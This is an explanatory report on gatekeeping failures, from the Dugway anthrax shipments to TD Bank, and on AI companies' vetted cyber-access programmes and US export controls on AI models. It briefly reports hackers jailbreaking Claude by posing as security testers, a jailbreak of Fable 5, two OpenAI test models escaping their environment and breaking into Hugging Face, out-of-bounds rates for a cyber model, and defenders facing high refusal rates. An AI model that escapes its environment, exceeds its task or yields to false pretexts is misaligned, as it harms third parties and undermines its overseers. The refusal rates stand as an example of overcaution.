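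In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew live anthrax from a supposedly dead sample sent by Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah. Defense Department investigators tested the 33 supposedly dead batches that Dugway still had and found live spores in 17. Dugway had been sending out such samples for about a decade. By July the investigators had traced them to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries, and the number of laboratories later more than doubled. About 30 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and nobody fell ill.

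Dugway checked for live spores, but it tested only a small part of each batch. Suppose a technician tests 5 per cent of a batch that contains ten live spores. The chance that none of the ten is in the tested part is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If none is, the batch would pass, and a recipient who used all of it could grow the live spores.

The Defense Department's review found no single cause and noted that scientists had no agreed standard for killing spores or confirming that they were dead. A later army inquiry criticized managers more, describing a complacent attitude to safety and recommending that the army hold 12 people accountable. Both explanations can be true, but the lack of a standard does not explain why the department's other laboratories had no such failures.

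The weakness was the exemption for dead spores, which relied on the sender's own test that the spores were dead. Checks on Dugway's identity, purpose and staff would not have revealed the problem, because Dugway was entitled to hold anthrax. Since 2017 the select agent rules have required laboratories to prove that their killing method works, test for any surviving agent and certify the result.

The broker Knight Capital also had every permission it needed. The SEC's market access rule had been in force for about a year when Knight began using new trading software on 1 August 2012. A technician had failed to install the software on one of eight servers, and an obsolete function on that server began sending orders without recognising that earlier ones had been filled.

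Knight Capital placed millions of unintended trades within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). When the orders stopped, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning, according to the SEC's order, quoted by Courthouse News.

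Knight had a limit on how much of its capital it would put at risk, and software that monitored its positions. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the software was not linked to the system that sent the orders, so staff could see the positions growing while the orders continued. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute, so an automatic limit of $300 million would have stopped them after about two minutes. If the loss had grown in proportion to the positions, it would have been about $21 million by then.

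Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, Advisor.ca reports. Nobody acted on them, partly because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Its trading loss was 38 times as large and nearly bankrupted the firm. According to Shavell's theory, a company that pays for its own accidents should want to prevent them, but Knight had apparently not recognised the risk. The rule was supposed to correct this, but it failed because nobody outside Knight had confirmed that the firm's limits worked.

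SEC rules already prohibited what Knight had done. In 2014 the SEC adopted stricter requirements for testing trading systems, but these applied mainly to exchanges and clearing houses. It proposed extending them to large brokers in 2023 and dropped the proposal two years later.

### A gatekeeper with a reason not to look

Knight lost its own money, but money laundering mostly harms people outside the bank. TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme.

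The Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* describes how, from January 2014 to October 2023, the bank did not update its controls to deal with known risks. Senior executives followed what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not supposed to grow from year to year, even as the bank and its risks grew. According to prosecutors, the bank's software did not monitor 92 per cent of transactions by volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024.

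Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank accounts over about four years. One launderer gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. Staff often recognised what was happening. Fortune (2024) reported that one manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL". The bank's own auditors and federal regulators had also repeatedly warned it about its monitoring.

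The law already required the missing checks, but it took about ten years for the penalties to become severe enough to outweigh the savings. They totalled $3.1 billion, including $1.89 billion to the Justice Department. That is about $320 million for each year of the offence, which may well exceed what the bank saved, but the executives who held down spending in 2014 could expect to have left before anyone paid. The case fits the economic account of a gatekeeper that weighs costs against fines, but only if its decision-makers look no more than a few years ahead.

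No new rule followed directly from the TD Bank case. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency capped the bank's American assets, a rare step that VoterVoice's *NJ's TD Bank pleads guilty to US charges* says regulators usually reserve for severe cases. A cap on growth is harder than a fine to treat as a business expense, because it continues until the regulator is satisfied. The bank also had to accept an independent monitor for three years.

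### A source left in an empty clinic

At the end of 1985 a private radiotherapy institute in Goiânia, a city in central Brazil, moved to new premises and left behind a treatment machine containing caesium-137, a strongly radioactive material. The institute's licence required it to notify Brazil's nuclear authority of such a change, but it did not. A demolition crew then partly destroyed the building and left the machine in the ruins.

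On 13 September 1987 two men took the part containing the source to sell as scrap. They damaged the capsule and sold it to a scrapyard owner, who saw that the powder inside glowed blue. He gave pieces of it to friends and relatives, some of whom put it on their skin. Several people became ill, but doctors did not at first suspect radiation. His wife thought the powder was to blame, and two weeks later she took what remained to a clinic by bus. A physicist identified it the next day.

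Four people died, including her and a six-year-old girl. The authorities examined about 112,000 people and found contamination on or in 249 of them. They also demolished houses and removed thousands of cubic metres of contaminated waste.

The institute was a real clinic that needed the source, so checking its identity or purpose when it applied would have made no difference. The licence condition that should have prevented the accident relied on the institute to report its own move. An inspector who visited at any time in the following 20 months would have found the source. A deposit for disposal would also have given the owners a reason to have the source removed, as the NRC's clean-up guarantees do for some American licensees.

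The accident became a standard argument for tracking sources until someone disposes of them. The IAEA's 2003 code of conduct, which is not legally binding, asks countries to keep a national register of the most dangerous sources and to ensure that someone takes responsibility for them at the end of their use. In 2007 the IAEA introduced a warning sign with a skull and a running figure, because many people who found abandoned sources did not understand the usual three-bladed symbol.

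### A laboratory that never applied

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that should have been empty. Inside she found laboratory equipment, about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some labelled with the names of diseases such as HIV. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab* describes what followed. (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, and the committee studies competition between it and the United States.)

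The company in the warehouse sold Covid tests. California had not licensed it as a laboratory or registered it as a producer of medical waste. Its operator, Jia Bei Zhu, was a Chinese citizen using the name David He, and a Canadian court had issued a warrant for his arrest. The officer alerted the FBI, which closed its inquiry about two months later because it believed the site held no weapons of mass destruction.

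The CDC visited in May 2023, after the local congressman intervened. It used the labels to list at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including the causes of tuberculosis and malaria, and reported no evidence of select agents. It did not test any samples, although many vials had coded labels or none and local officials offered to pay for testing. In July, people clearing the building reported a freezer labelled "Ebola". They had no photograph of the label, and they destroyed the contents before the CDC answered their email about it.

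A CDC official told Newsweek that the committee's report contained numerous inaccuracies and that the agency had no power to investigate or seize samples on its own. The committee replied that the city's request and a court order had given the CDC that power. Whoever is right about the law, the select agent rules work best when a laboratory has declared what it holds, and in Reedley the CDC had only the labels as evidence of what was there.

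In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of 12 offences. The Justice Department's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator* says he sold more than a million faulty Chinese tests as American-made, for nearly $4 million, and lied about his identity to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). None of the charges was for possessing pathogens. The department also said the FDA, CDC and FBI had found that the mice and pathogens were left over from a failed attempt to make tests and had posed no risk to humans. That plausibly explains the labelled vials, but nobody can now confirm it for those that local officials destroyed untested.

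Zhu also had links to a second site, a house in Las Vegas that investigators searched in February 2026 after a tip from someone who had worked there. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* reported that property records connected the house to a company registered under the name David He. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reported that in late October the court set 16 November for a hearing on Zhu's request for a new trial and 14 December for his sentencing.

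An earlier chance to stop Zhu came in mid-2022, when a dissatisfied customer sued the company and a court-ordered inspection of its previous building, in Fresno, found pathogens and toxins stored in juice and soda containers. Zhu then moved to Reedley and changed the company's name. The inspection was part of a commercial dispute, and no agency had a clear duty to track the pathogens to the new site.

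The CDC noted that American laboratories had supplied many of the pathogens. A supplier that checked whether its customer had a licence might have refused to sell, and the same check could have stopped Larry Wayne Harris in 1995. The lack of laws on small independent laboratories was still under debate when the Los Angeles Times covered the verdict in *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026). A law that only required such laboratories to register would probably not have caught a man living under a false name. It would work better if suppliers also had to refuse unregistered buyers.

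### What better screening could have prevented

The table compares the seven cases. "Screening" means checking an applicant's identity, background and purpose before granting access.

| Case | Would stricter screening have prevented it? | A more promising check |
|---|---|---|
| Khan | Probably not, since his motive seems to have come later | Keeping him to the work his clearance covered |
| Anthrax letters | Possibly, if the FBI was right about Ivins | Continued assessment of staff |
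| Dugway | No | A more sensitive test for live spores |
| Knight Capital | No | An automatic limit on orders |
| TD Bank | Not of the bank, but better checks on its customers would have helped | Monitoring all types of payment |
| Goiânia | No | A visit to the clinic before or after it moved |
| Reedley | No, because the company did not apply | Suppliers' checks on the buyer |

Nobody at Dugway, Knight or Goiânia intended any harm, so even a perfect test of intentions would not have helped. All three organisations could also have passed a test of competence when they applied. The danger arose later, from a flawed routine at Dugway, a software update at Knight and a change of address at Goiânia. Regulators can partly address this by requiring fresh checks when something important changes, but the Goiânia institute ignored such a requirement, so regulators also need a way to learn of changes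 that licence holders do not report.

In these cases, someone usually had relevant information in time. Veerman had seen the drawings, Knight's staff had received the emails, TD's employees were joking about the launderers, and the inspectors in Fresno had found the pathogens. But the information did not reach anyone with both the power and a reason to act. Rules that protect people who report a colleague, or that let a surveillance system stop an order without waiting for a manager, address this problem more directly than screening, which collects information from applicants.

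Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. Knight's staff may have received similar emails on many ordinary days, and laboratories get complaints about colleagues who have done nothing wrong. To judge whether someone should have acted on a warning, disaster investigators would need to know how many similar warnings were false alarms, but they seldom count those.

### Failures that come to light

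Successful checks get much less attention than failed ones. A foreign seller exposed the GAO's forged licence by telephoning a state regulator, and the public learned of it only because the buyer was the GAO. If the buyer had been a criminal, the police might have kept the case quiet, and the seller would have had little reason to publicise a lost sale.

Some failures are much easier to notice than others. Knight's losses were obvious the same morning, while Dugway sent out live anthrax for about ten years before a recipient discovered it. In 2016 the GAO looked for other cases of laboratories failing to kill dangerous pathogens completely. The Federal Select Agent Program had counted 10 between 2003 and 2015, and the GAO found 11 more. Case reports therefore probably undercount failures that cause no immediate harm.

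The large share of licence holders among the seven cases could even be a sign that screening works. Suppose 100 malicious people apply for access, the gatekeeper stops 95 of them, and ten people who already have access turn to crime. Investigators would find ten insiders and five wrongful admissions, and might conclude that screening applicants matters less than watching staff. Without screening, they would find ten insiders and 100 wrongful admissions.

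## Access programmes run by AI companies

Unlike a laboratory that stores pathogens, an AI company that hosts its model can record everything an approved user does with it. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on this ability in their trusted access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities withheld from ordinary accounts.

The largest programmes are for computer security. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may want to repair it or break into it, and the request can look the same either way. Ordinary models therefore refuse some legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Most of what is known about how the programmes work comes from the companies.

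### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that automated monitors looked for suspicious requests and might interrupt legitimate work. People who proved their identity would face fewer interruptions, and a few invited organisations could use more permissive models. Approved users were still prohibited from stealing data, creating malware or testing other people's systems without authorisation.

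In April OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model retrained to refuse security work less often. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model built specifically for defensive cybersecurity* put the first group at a few hundred users. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants, including seven banks. OpenAI had also given the model to the American and British governments' AI testing institutes.

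Since August the programme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks, such as when a bank hires someone to break into its own network. The table follows OpenAI's current published rules.

| | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | No application | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| GPT-6 Sol, a general model | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
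| GPT-6 Astra, a more capable general model | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access after a further approval |

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it widely but kept the standard safeguards for most customers. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained for security research, to only a small group of Red customers.

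The difference between the tiers can be very large. Shivam's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* reports how OpenAI's models handled advanced requests, such as ones to get past a login, in the company's own test. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it was built on, completed 1.5 per cent for ordinary users and 2 per cent for Blue users. Blue approval therefore made almost no difference to this kind of work. But OpenAI chose the requests and intends Blue for other tasks, so the test does not measure how much Blue helps an ordinary defender.

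### A security tester applies

A freelance security tester who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme and have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI first requires her to secure her account by registering two ways of signing in. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device that stores a secret nobody can copy to another device. She can no longer sign in with a password or a code sent by text message.

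She then proves her identity through Persona, an outside verification company. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, know-your-customer (KYC) checks and other signals, such as the condition of her device. OpenAI also considers the risk, her intended use and her ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and it can refuse her even if she completes every step.

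The identity check establishes who opened the account, and the security key makes it harder for a thief to take the account over. The key also makes the account less convenient to sell, because the buyer needs the device. Like a bank's identity records, both measures make the account holder easier to trace if she misuses the model, but they don't show what she intends to do.

OpenAI first told existing individual members to have a hardware key by 1 September, then extended the deadline to 1 October. A member who turns off the required security settings can lose approval and must verify her identity and apply again. If she loses every way of signing in and her recovery keys, she may lose the account permanently, and OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the protection. These rules burden honest users, but a stolen account with fewer safeguards would be valuable to a criminal.

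### A company applies

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for companies. The company fills in a form, and Persona checks the business. OpenAI then reviews whether the company is suitable and decides which tier and models it can use. Access is off by default, so a company administrator turns it on for approved staff. As with radioactive sources, the company therefore has much of the responsibility for controlling which employees have access.

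The company may use Daybreak only for its own security work, on systems it owns or has permission to test. It cannot resell access or build it into a product for customers, but companies that want to do so can apply to a separate partner programme. Red customers must use a single company login for their staff, and requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must by default come from an approved network.

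OpenAI says on its request form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". It combines them with safeguards that still block some requests after access is approved.

Monitoring is harder when OpenAI keeps no record of a customer's requests. Some customers want this arrangement, known as zero data retention, because they send confidential code. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit permissive models in these cases. The warning also covered customers who reach the models through another company's cloud service, where OpenAI may not know who the user is or what they are doing. By November, it generally required zero-retention customers of GPT-6 Cyber to use an additional safety-processing system. Customers who come through Amazon's cloud service still need OpenAI's approval.

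### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It first gave access to a small group that it mostly chose itself: 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It offered up to $100 million in free use. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through another programme.

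In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of their software could be catastrophic, and for most of them it could affect over 100 million people. This criterion selects organisations with the most to protect, but it does not show that their employees are trustworthy. Anthropic also said that each organisation had to meet its security requirements, which the announcement did not list. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the new members.

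Anthropic said its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need such tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of that number. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place.

The next models, in June, came in two forms. Fable 5, for ordinary customers, had safeguards that diverted some security requests away from the model. Mythos 5 was less restricted and available only to selected users. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5, so the safeguards might also divert legitimate work. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic made Mythos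 5's security capabilities more widely available, partly through its partners' products, which let customers benefit from the model without having unrestricted use of it.

### Applying to Anthropic

Security professionals outside Glasswing can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The program distinguishes uses that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from work that could be defensive or harmful. Cycode, a security company that joined, says only the second kind can be unblocked. Anthropic reviews the applications itself, according to Lagonsin (2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*).

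An Anthropic approval message, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), says the company adjusted the safeguards on named accounts to allow the uses the applicant described. The approval therefore covers the applicant's purpose as well as the applicant. An earlier version of the programme's rules required customers to let Anthropic retain their data, and customers with zero data retention had to set up a separate workspace.

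On 6 October Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into one called Specialized Access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that applicants need a paid plan, an API account with billing set up, or a linked account with another cloud provider. The two companies' systems have become more alike, as both now have an open application and several levels of access.

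In 2026 Anthropic also began asking some users of its chatbot, Claude, to prove their identity. The request may appear when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users need a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic does not accept photocopies or digital IDs. The check usually takes less than five minutes.

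Anthropic also uses Persona, so a forged document that deceived Persona might help someone at both companies, although each company makes its own decision about access. Anthropic says that it shares verification data only with Persona, unless the law requires otherwise. This protects users' privacy, but if Anthropic refused an applicant who then applied to OpenAI, OpenAI would not learn of the refusal from those records.

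### Biology and Google's programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic also make exceptions to their biology safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special access programme for vetted customers in areas such as biodefence. OpenAI would assess the benefits of each customer's research and the customer's biosecurity controls before giving them more detailed answers. The models would still refuse requests about weapons. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 and said it could exempt vetted users whose legitimate research those safeguards blocked.

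Google DeepMind controls access to AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. Since November 2024, researchers at universities and other non-commercial organisations have been able to apply to download its weights. Google DeepMind decides on applications at its sole discretion and aims to reply within two or three working days. Users may not pass the weights on or use them commercially. These limits probably have a commercial purpose as well as a safety one, since a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, uses the technology to develop drugs.

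For computer security, Google offered an experimental model called Sec-Gemini in April 2025. Selected organisations and professionals could request free access for research.

The table compares the main schemes. "Employer" means whether the gatekeeper checks the organisation the user works for.

| Scheme | Identity and employer | Purpose and competence | Monitoring | Withdrawal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
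| Daybreak, individuals | Government ID and KYC checks; may ask about the employer | Reviews intended use; may ask about security experience | Automated checks on requests | Approval can end if security settings or the plan no longer qualify | Sometimes a second attempt; support staff cannot overturn a refusal |
| Daybreak, organisations | Check of the business | Reviews planned work and security capabilities | Automated checks, with more for GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI can end access | Support staff cannot overturn a refusal |
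| Project Glasswing (April to October) | Anthropic selected most organisations | Importance of the software; unspecified security requirements | No details in the announcements | Anthropic could end access | None in the announcements |
| Cyber Verification Program | Application; ID if requested | Reviews the described use and professional need | Automated blocking of prohibited uses | Anthropic can ban the account | A form for banned accounts |
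| AlphaFold 3 weights | Application from a non-commercial organisation | Non-commercial research | None after download | Permission can end, but the copy remains | Google DeepMind has sole discretion |

### Refusals without reasons

OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programme pages do not state how many applicants each company refused or how long a decision usually takes. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate an approval rate or tell how many honest people gave up on getting access.

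Complaints on OpenAI's user forum suggest that the company has wrongly refused some applicants. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user says that he passed Persona's check but OpenAI found him ineligible, and that support staff could not tell him why. He adds that Anthropic had approved him immediately. Another user writes in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* that he had been a member since April. His work account could not use the new security settings, so he followed OpenAI's advice to open a personal one, which OpenAI then refused.

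Nobody has confirmed these accounts, and people with no complaint seldom write to a forum. But OpenAI has admitted at least one error, a fault in its verification process. It corrected the fault, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue members and apologised for the disruption. The members had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval.

OpenAI's support staff cannot change a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. The company has an appeal form for people whose whole account it has closed, but closing an account is a different decision from refusing verification. An applicant who does not know why she failed cannot correct a mistake in her records, and may not know whether it is worth trying again.

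### Misuse and evasion

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number. They told the model they worked for a security company and were carrying out legitimate tests. A model cannot verify such a claim from the conversation alone, which is a good reason to check the user's identity and employer separately. Such checks might still fail against a state that can set up a convincing front company.

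Glasswing had a security problem in its first month. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group had used Mythos Preview without authorisation, through a contractor's access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Careful selection of the 50 or so partners would not have prevented this, because the group had never applied for access.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities, partly through services that resold access. According to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*, OpenAI has also reported more attempts at misuse, including by groups trying to copy its models. Identity checks make such schemes more expensive. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked some organisations for an ID document before they can use its advanced models, and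 one document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update.

Checks on applicants could not have helped prevent the best-known incident of 2026, because OpenAI both controlled access to the models and was using them itself. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model with fewer refusals, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Shivam reports that they were looking for solutions to the test.

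A model that exceeds its instructions could cause similar damage even when the customer is honest. OpenAI measured how often GPT-6 Cyber does this without the safety instructions it adds for customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the model went out of bounds in 0.07 per cent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Real customers' tasks may differ from OpenAI's tests, and its results have had little independent verification.

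No independent investigator appears to have tested these programmes with fictitious applicants and published the results, as the GAO did for radioactive material licensing. The known incidents alone are not enough to estimate how often the companies admit someone they should refuse.

### Should the companies decide?

The companies can change their rules quickly. Between February and November 2026, OpenAI launched its programme, reorganised its tiers, introduced four specialised models and began requiring hardware keys. The NRC, by contrast, spent more than two years on its Category 3 rule and then abandoned it. A company also knows its own model better than a government official does. If it sees approved users misusing a new capability, it can block those requests the same day without closing every account.

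A company's commercial interests can affect whom it admits. OpenAI and Anthropic generally require applicants to be paying customers, and one of the forum users wrote that the refusal was his only reason for not buying a more expensive OpenAI plan. This gives OpenAI a reason to approve applicants. OpenAI says that a purchase cannot guarantee access, but outsiders cannot check how it decides whom to approve.

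Glasswing raises a similar concern. Its launch partners include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell access to Anthropic's models, and Amazon and Google also invest in the company. Other launch partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and gained early use of a tool that smaller competitors lacked. Anthropic had a good reason to choose these companies, because many people depend on their software. But without full selection criteria, nobody can tell whether a competitor with equally important software would have had the same chance.

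OpenAI promised in April to use "clear, objective criteria" and said it did not want to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". Some of its requirements are objective, such as a minimum age and a hardware key, but assessing an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity takes judgement, and OpenAI does not explain how much that ability counts. Like the NRC, the companies have a security reason not to publish every detail, but they could let an independent reviewer see the criteria and reconsider refusals. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, though it did not propose giving that body control over admissions.

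A company's refusal to grant access also has less effect as rivals catch up. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. According to TechCrunch, as cited by The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The researchers must either qualify for Red or use the same open-weight models, which don't require an application.

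## The United States government's control of access to AI models

The US government first tried to control access to AI models through export law. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable models, unless the developer had published them. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*). The administration promised a replacement, but the list of controlled exports still had no entry for model weights when officials wanted to restrict a model in June 2026.

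### A voluntary review

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. An early draft would have made government review of new models mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A later draft made review voluntary but gave the government 90 days with each model. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, writes that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it began, reportedly because the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had called to object. Twelve days later Trump signed the final version, which set a limit of 30 days.

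The order tells the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners are meant to use the model to strengthen important computer systems before others can use it to attack them. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners before its public release.

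The clause that disclaims mandatory licensing applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order therefore didn't stop the Commerce Department from imposing a licence requirement under export law ten days later.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor had already been testing new models from OpenAI and Anthropic under public agreements since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and by then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Under the order, the NSA decides which models are covered, and the standards agency that includes CAISI is only consulted about the tests.

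### A licence for every foreign user

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, to a small number of Glasswing members. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Senior officials then argued with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a series of calls. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that one official told Politico export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

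The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent his "is informed" letter on 12 June. Such letters let the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without first consulting the public. The department had often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but this one covered every foreign national, including those Anthropic employed. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, The Straits Times reported.

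The letter applied to some people inside the United States because of the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. A Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa could no longer use Fable 5 unless Anthropic got a licence, but a colleague with permanent residence still could.

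Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Even customers who had proved their identity might not have proved their nationality, because an American driving licence does not show it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality in future.

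### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, he feared that these services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. That fear would justify keeping the models from Chinese and Russian agencies, but it is a weaker reason to require a licence for a hospital in Norway.

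It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as exporting it. Under the export regulations, a deemed export is a release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never sees the weights or the code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked this power.

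The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, as Anthropic itself had accused Chinese companies of doing. Harvard Law Review argues that the mere possibility of copying a model should not make access to it a deemed export. The regulations do not treat giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code.

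In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests a stronger argument for the government, which is that a particular answer from a model might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop hacking tools. This could justify controlling dangerous answers, but to ban all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block such answers. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible and the facts unclear.

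One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the requirement a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

Four members of the House, two from each party, had already sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked who had tested the model, whether other models could do the same things, what Anthropic had to do to regain access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. A British financial firm facing refusal would have received written reasons and had a right of appeal.

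### Two accounts of the danger

Sacks said the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that another official blamed the company's "recklessness".

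Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic later reviewed Amazon's report and confirmed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded.

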